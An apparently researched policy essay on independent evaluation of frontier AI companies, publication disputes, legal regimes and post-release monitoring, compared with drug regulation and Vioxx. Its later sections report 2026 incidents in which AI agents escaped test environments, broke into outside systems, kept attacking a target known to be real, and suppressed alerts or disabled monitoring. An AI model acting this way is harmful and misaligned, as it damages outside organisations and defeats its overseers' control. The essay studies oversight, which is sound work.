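| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

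*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each claim could turn out to be false. A reviewer would break down a safety case in much the same way. The paper stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Six people will spend four months on the project, or about two staff-years. The FDA's review programme uses about 43 staff-years per drug application, though the programme also does other work.

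Transluce's project with OpenAI lasts six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the two organizations intend to follow it with about eight more weeks in early 2027. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work looks more like consulting than checking because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers debug their models.

Critics quickly compared the terms with Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointing out that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project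 is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

That last omission seems the most serious. A company can learn a lot about its models from its own tests, but it is badly placed to certify that it kept its promises, and Amodei had put checking this first among the evaluators' tasks. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The agreements are still better than what evaluators had in the summer, when they could not even disclose that OpenAI had redacted something.

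If an employee tells Apollo about a problem in conversation, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. At Boeing, the regulator never heard of an employee's concerns about the 737 MAX. Under Apollo's terms, an outsider would hear of such concerns, provided that the employee was on the approved list or willing to have OpenAI informed, but the public might learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

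### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish in talks with them. The Indian Express reported in its version of the story that Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

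The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, especially if one evaluator works at several companies. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The fear has some basis, as METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models in March and searched its systems for weaknesses in May. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses.

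Evidence of risk is often also a trade secret. For example, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this at the top and lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

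Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster, and so increase the danger METR was studying. This is a serious argument against publishing everything. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment, as well as its honesty, about data they can't see.

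In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed rules, but AI companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Outsiders can't develop those standards if only a few people have seen the evidence behind each verdict.

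A second evaluator could see the unredacted report, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for dangerous test details. If two teams with different funders read the same evidence and disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was ambiguous without learning any secrets. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people, a smaller concession than publishing the report.

The new top-tier terms may also help. McCandlish described METR's study as separate from the embedded programme, so the older, broader right of redaction applied to it. According to UA.News, the new agreement lets Anthropic redact customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Much of what Anthropic removed in November may not fit any of these categories, and METR's next report should show how narrowly the company interprets them.

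### What evaluators risk by being critical

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still depend on its cooperation. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR did only three without the developer's involvement, all of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. It needed an invitation, or at least cooperation, to do the other 12 as it did.

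METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions they disclosed, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

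Employees who talk to evaluators may run a greater risk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the same report. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI said they had improperly shared information during a safety collaboration with outsiders. The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI was justified. All three called the November terms a retreat from Altman's pledge, and one, Mikita Balesni, recalled evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access to safety information after Altman had publicly promised far more. Even if the dismissals were fair, they give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators, which makes working on site less useful to the evaluators.

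In September, evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's top tier gives METR much of this. OpenAI's terms provide less of it, though Apollo's right to explain its limits is a real protection, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

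Some critics think that better terms would not be enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules on auditors' independence would force accountants in a similar position to step aside.

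Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. If it found that Anthropic had broken a commitment, the most it could do is say so. But METR's record on independence is better than the critique implies, because it has published a concern that a checker who passes nearly everything would have left out. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

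### What the law requires

Nearly everything described so far is voluntary. In late September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document lists four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't specify how evaluations should work, so a company can satisfy it by choosing its own evaluator and negotiating the terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

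Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, that exception could matter a great deal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show this in another way.

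In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, only requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, so a company that used none can still release the model if it discloses that.

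California's SB 53 forbids large developers to break their own frameworks, so an evaluator who shows that one did would give the attorney general grounds to sue. The state sued OpenAI in November, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Companies now have a legal reason to follow their frameworks, but also a new reason to be careful about what they show evaluators.

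### Licensed verification organisations

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, proposes a market of private "independent verification organisations". Governments would set safety standards for outcomes and license these organisations to certify that developers meet the standards. Developers that joined voluntarily would receive partial protection from certain lawsuits. A verification organisation could lose its licence if its clients failed to meet the standards. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a similar idea in 2023, in which the private regulators could also impose penalties.

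Supporters hope that competition will push verifiers to improve their methods, which the field badly needs because it has no settled ones. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that verifiers would compete to be quick, cheap and undemanding, because developers will prefer that, as banks did with the rating agencies before 2008. Those agencies also had government recognition, and the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened the firms' survival. Scholl adds that buyers of AI may not demand strictness either, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

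The pollution audits in Gujarat support Scholl, because auditors there passed most violations even though they could lose their certificates for false reports. Licensing might have stopped a laboratory like Industrial Bio-Test from inventing data for years if it came with inspections of raw records, but it would not have stopped the rating agencies.

Scholl acknowledges that random assignment would remove the incentive to be lenient, but argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The second claim is less convincing, because the randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat could not compete for clients, and their reports still improved when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Verifiers can therefore have a reason to improve without competing for customers, if somebody can measure their accuracy.

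A regulator could give each verifier some models with planted faults, such as a hidden objective, mixed in with ordinary ones. This would help show which verifiers miss faults without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose that a strict verifier detects 90% of the faults and a lax one detects 10%. With only five faulty models, the strict verifier would have a 99% chance of finding at least three, and the lax one less than 1%. The test would be expensive, because a serious evaluation takes weeks, and it would measure only how well verifiers detect faults that somebody has thought to plant, but the public would still learn more from it than from a licence.

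### Pooled funding and government evaluators

Under a pooled fund, all developers would pay a levy, and a body they don't control would choose and pay the evaluators. This would have prevented the conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits and at the rating agencies. It would help evaluators that need commercial income more than it would help METR, which already refuses the companies' money. The fund would not give evaluators access to a developer's employees or transcripts. A developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could offer a short list of approved employees and an incomplete set of transcripts, and the evaluator would have no more power to object than METR and Redwood had in July.

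Only a government can compel access or stop a release. Its evaluators could read trade secrets in confidence, as the FDA does, and a company could not end the relationship after a bad report. With their own copy of the data, they could catch selective reporting, as the FDA's reviewers could with the antidepressant trials. The same powers would have addressed the gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts, because withholding the missing parts would have been an offence.

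The Federal Aviation Administration had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX but did not use it, because it relied on Boeing's staff for much of the work. Governments that hire too few specialists would have to rely on AI companies in the same way. Political control is another risk. Scholl doubts that any arrangement can protect the facts from politics, and points out that vaccines are safe but have become politically contested. A government that wants its country's companies to beat foreign rivals may also prefer not to examine them too closely.

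Of these options, giving outside evaluators a legal right of access would address the weakness that the events of 2026 exposed most often, and lawmakers could do so before anyone decides who should employ the evaluators. The law could require developers to admit a qualified evaluator, let staff talk to it without needing permission or facing retaliation, and allow it to publish its conclusions with a description of anything redacted. Anthropic has already agreed to most of this with METR. A law would keep the terms in place even if a report damaged the company, and would apply them to developers that have not invited outside evaluators.

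## What is learned after release

Even an evaluator with full access can examine only what exists before release. Drug trials, for example, miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Approval therefore means that the evidence so far supports the safety claim, and regulators expect to revise their judgement as more people use the product.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of about 12 years. Of these, 71 (32%) had a serious safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest) or a public safety alert. Only three were withdrawn. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval.

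### How regulators monitor a drug

The oldest method is the spontaneous report. In the United States, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and companies must report serious, unexpected ones within 15 days, even if no one has shown that the drug caused them. Such reports cover every patient at little cost. They work best for harms that are otherwise very rare, such as the limb defects that revealed thalidomide's dangers.

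Most side effects never reach a regulator, though. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the typical system missed about 94% of them. Regulators also can't tell from the reports how many people took the drug, so they compare proportions instead of calculating rates. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure (2%), against 2,500 of the 500,000 reports about all other drugs (0.5%). The proportional reporting ratio is 2 / 0.5, or 4. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation.

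Under-reporting cancels out of this ratio if it affects all drugs and side effects equally, but it rarely does. For example, news coverage of one drug's effect on the liver prompts more reports of liver problems with that drug. A signal is therefore a reason to look further, often in a large database of insurance claims or medical records. The FDA's Sentinel system lets analysts compare people who took a drug with similar people who took another. These databases show how many of the people they cover took each drug, which the reports don't. But doctors choose who gets which drug, so the groups may differ in ways that the records don't show.

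Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order companies to run studies after approval, but many of these studies are slow. Steven Woloshin and colleagues (2017) checked 614 studies that companies had agreed or been told to do in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed about half and had not started a fifth. If the evidence of harm is strong enough, the FDA can order a change to the label, restrict who may receive the drug, or press the company to withdraw it.

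### Vioxx

In May 1999 the FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, for arthritis and short-term pain. It damaged the stomach less than older painkillers. The trials had included about 5,000 patients, too few of whom had heart attacks to show whether the drug affected the heart. There was already reason to investigate this, because a Merck-funded study suggested that the drug suppressed a substance that prevents blood clots but not one that promotes them.

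In 2000 a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis confirmed that Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than the older drug naproxen. But 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The Vioxx label did not describe the finding until April 2002.

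The trial that ended the dispute was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps. It compared the drug with placebo in 2,586 patients over three years. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred at 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo (risk ratio 1.92, confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). That is about one extra event a year for every 140 patients taking the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

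David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied risk ratios from trials to prescription numbers, so the estimate depends on how well trial results carry over to ordinary patients. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials available at the end of 2000 and found that the risk of a heart attack was already 2.3 times as high on Vioxx, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.33. The drug stayed on sale for almost four more years, about 70% of its time on the market. If the harm was spread evenly over the whole period, some 60,000 to 100,000 of the extra cases came after 2000.

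Spontaneous reports were badly suited to finding this harm, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor who treated one had little reason to suspect a painkiller. The burden of proof had also shifted. Before approval, Merck had to show that the drug was safe enough to sell. Afterwards, the FDA could not yet order a new trial or a label change, so it had to negotiate with a company earning more than $2 billion a year from the drug.

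### Who must report an AI failure

Manufacturers of AI tools that diagnose or treat patients must report deaths and serious injuries under the FDA's rules for medical devices. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) read the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices and found that only 9% mentioned a forward-looking study after release, though some companies may monitor their devices without saying so in the summary. Monitoring matters because a tool's accuracy can fall when a hospital changes its equipment or its mix of patients, and a doctor who misses a tumour may never learn that the software missed it too.

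For general-purpose models the reporting rules are newer and differ by place.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

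California's reporting deadlines are about as short as those for drugs, but the trigger is much narrower, since drug companies must also report smaller harms. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts as a critical safety incident, including outsiders gaining access to a model's weights, a loss of control that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. According to Mission Local, the state said that the attack on Hugging Face in July did not meet the reporting threshold. This was probably because nobody had died or been hurt.

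The public sees little of what companies do report. CalMatters (2025) explains that nobody can obtain the reports through public records requests, and that companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions that legislators receive. From 2027 the state will publish a summary. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws and identifies gaps, including whether the government will learn enough about serious incidents. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that OpenAI has asked the state to expand the law's safeguards.

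### What usage records reveal

Unlike a drug company, an AI company that hosts its model can keep a record of every use. In September 2025 Anthropic found through its own monitoring that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It closed the accounts and warned the victims. A spontaneous reporting system could not have identified the tool so quickly, because the victims could not have known which model the attackers used.

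The records cover only requests and replies, so the company will not see it if a user copies instructions out of a conversation and acts on them a year later. A developer cannot monitor a model whose weights anyone can download. Monitoring can also fail within the company. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

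### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents of July and August 2026 tested the safety claim that dangerous models are sealed off from the outside world during evaluation, which companies had considered almost too obvious to examine.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how its models broke into Hugging Face, obtained a limited amount of private data there, and took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Early signs had appeared in May, and an internal team noticed some late that month. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what the team had seen, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first sign in its records, and the company connected the two events the next day.

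The filters and monitors that protect OpenAI's public models were not running on these evaluations. The company later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The second figure may overstate how well the monitoring would catch a different incident, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this one.

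The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Three cases are far too few to show that newer models behave better, as Anthropic acknowledges.

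Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The absence of complaints was therefore almost worthless as evidence that the tests were contained. A review of a random 10,000 of the 141,006 runs would also have missed all six about 64% of the time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and that its security work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The same post mentions a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

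The two companies' assurances failed for different reasons. OpenAI had tested its sealed environment, but the models found flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic and its testing partner had each misunderstood what the other had set up, and a simple check before the tests would have shown that the connection was open. Neither failure refutes what the companies said about their released products, which had more protection. But a safety claim that covers only the released product leaves out an earlier period in which the same model, with fewer safeguards, can already harm outsiders, so monitoring has to begin during training and testing.

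### A safety claim goes to court

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's office alleges that the company assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The suit relies on public nuisance law and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court may therefore have to decide whether a safety claim was misleading when the company made it, which no regulator examined beforehand.

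California has to prove its case, and no court has yet ruled on it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 incidents in the complaint are cases of lost control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

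The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, so if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, though a court could count differently. The request that OpenAI give up profits and change its practices matters more. For comparison, Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx. Such large payments give companies a reason to be careful, but they come years after the harm and could not undo the heart attacks.

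Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that companies would not publish, as with the Monsanto email about glyphosate. Other companies may respond by searching less thoroughly for incidents or recording less of what they find. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots avoid a penalty for unintentional mistakes if they promptly report them to a confidential system run by NASA. Accidents and crimes get no such protection. A similar system for AI could protect prompt reports of incidents while still allowing prosecution for false public assurances.

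### The case for releasing early

Some people instead conclude that, because real use reveals what tests can't, companies should release early, watch closely and correct their mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argue that broadly distributed power is safer because more people can help society adapt. They compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving.

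In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) makes a more limited argument, about risk management rather than the models themselves. He argues that mature methods for judging AI risk could take decades to develop, and that some questions, such as how much a future model would help someone make a weapon, may have no solid answer until the model exists, when the danger may already be serious. He therefore wants companies to publish rough safety commitments early, try them out and revise them when problems appear. He thinks critics should pay less attention to how rigorous the first version is and more to whether the company updates it and resolves the questions it left open.

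That is good advice for a field without established methods, but a revision isn't necessarily an improvement. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause was also a revision. Unless a company publishes the observations that led to a change, outsiders can't tell whether it learned something or just loosened its commitments.

A staged release applies the same idea to the product while limiting the possible harm. Drug trials work this way, moving from a few volunteers to thousands of patients. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, partly to see how people would misuse the smaller ones. If a product harms 1 user in 10,000, releasing it to 10 million people at once would harm about 1,000. A first stage of 30,000 people would harm about three on average, with a 95% chance of harming at least one, which could be enough for a warning.

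A staged release works only if harms are noticed and reported. If just 6% are reported, as with a typical drug, the first stage has only a 16% chance of producing at least one report. Raising that chance to 95% would take 500,000 users, about 50 of whom would be harmed. Better reporting therefore makes a staged release faster and safer.

### Four conditions

Learning from release makes sense when the harm is visible, limited in size, attributable to the product and reversible. Everyday chatbot errors, such as a wrong date in a summary, mostly meet these four conditions. The worst risks from frontier models meet them much less well.

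A failure after release must be visible for anyone to learn from it. Users notice a crash or an insult but may miss subtly bad advice, and two organisations failed to notice that a model had broken into their systems. A model that conceals its misbehaviour would be even harder to catch.

A staged release caps the number of users, which limits harm only if each user can do limited harm. One patient's reaction to a pill doesn't make the next patient ill, but copies of a model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times within hours, and agents can pass discoveries to one another, as OpenAI's did. If one user could start an epidemic with a model's help, even a first stage of 1,000 people puts no useful limit on the harm.

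Harm from AI is sometimes easier to attribute than harm from drugs. OpenAI could use its logs to trace the attack on Hugging Face to particular agents, whereas no doctor could tell which heart attacks Vioxx had caused. But this kind of tracing works only while the company holds the records. If an attacker used several models, or one running on a private computer, investigators might never establish which model had enabled the attack.

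An AI release is only partly reversible. A company can switch off a hosted model in minutes, faster than any drug recall, but it can't recall weights that have been downloaded or stolen, or make users forget what they learned. In Altman and Pachocki's comparison, car makers can redesign next year's model after a crash because the crash doesn't prevent anyone from building the next car. A large enough AI failure might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

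The same model can therefore be suitable for early release for one use but not for another. A developer could offer general writing help widely while restricting laboratory or hacking abilities with filters and vetted access. Because the case for release would then depend entirely on the filters, the developer would need evidence that they work before release.

### Anthropic slows down

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment, and no particular incident prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment,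 it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

The pause on release reflects the view that filters should be proven before customers use them rather than fixed after customers find the gaps. The 14-day wait recognises that internal use is a kind of release, and it gives staff time to find problems before a model helps to build its successor. Two weeks may be too short, since OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents had been doing, even though it already had the early evidence.

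Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research. Anthropic's share-offering prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, so part of the announcement was not new. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but that doesn't show it makes anyone safer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the premise that careful operation can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" even if other companies copy them.

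According to WPXI, Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If Anthropic published the standard it will use, the METR staff already working inside the company could report whether it had met it.
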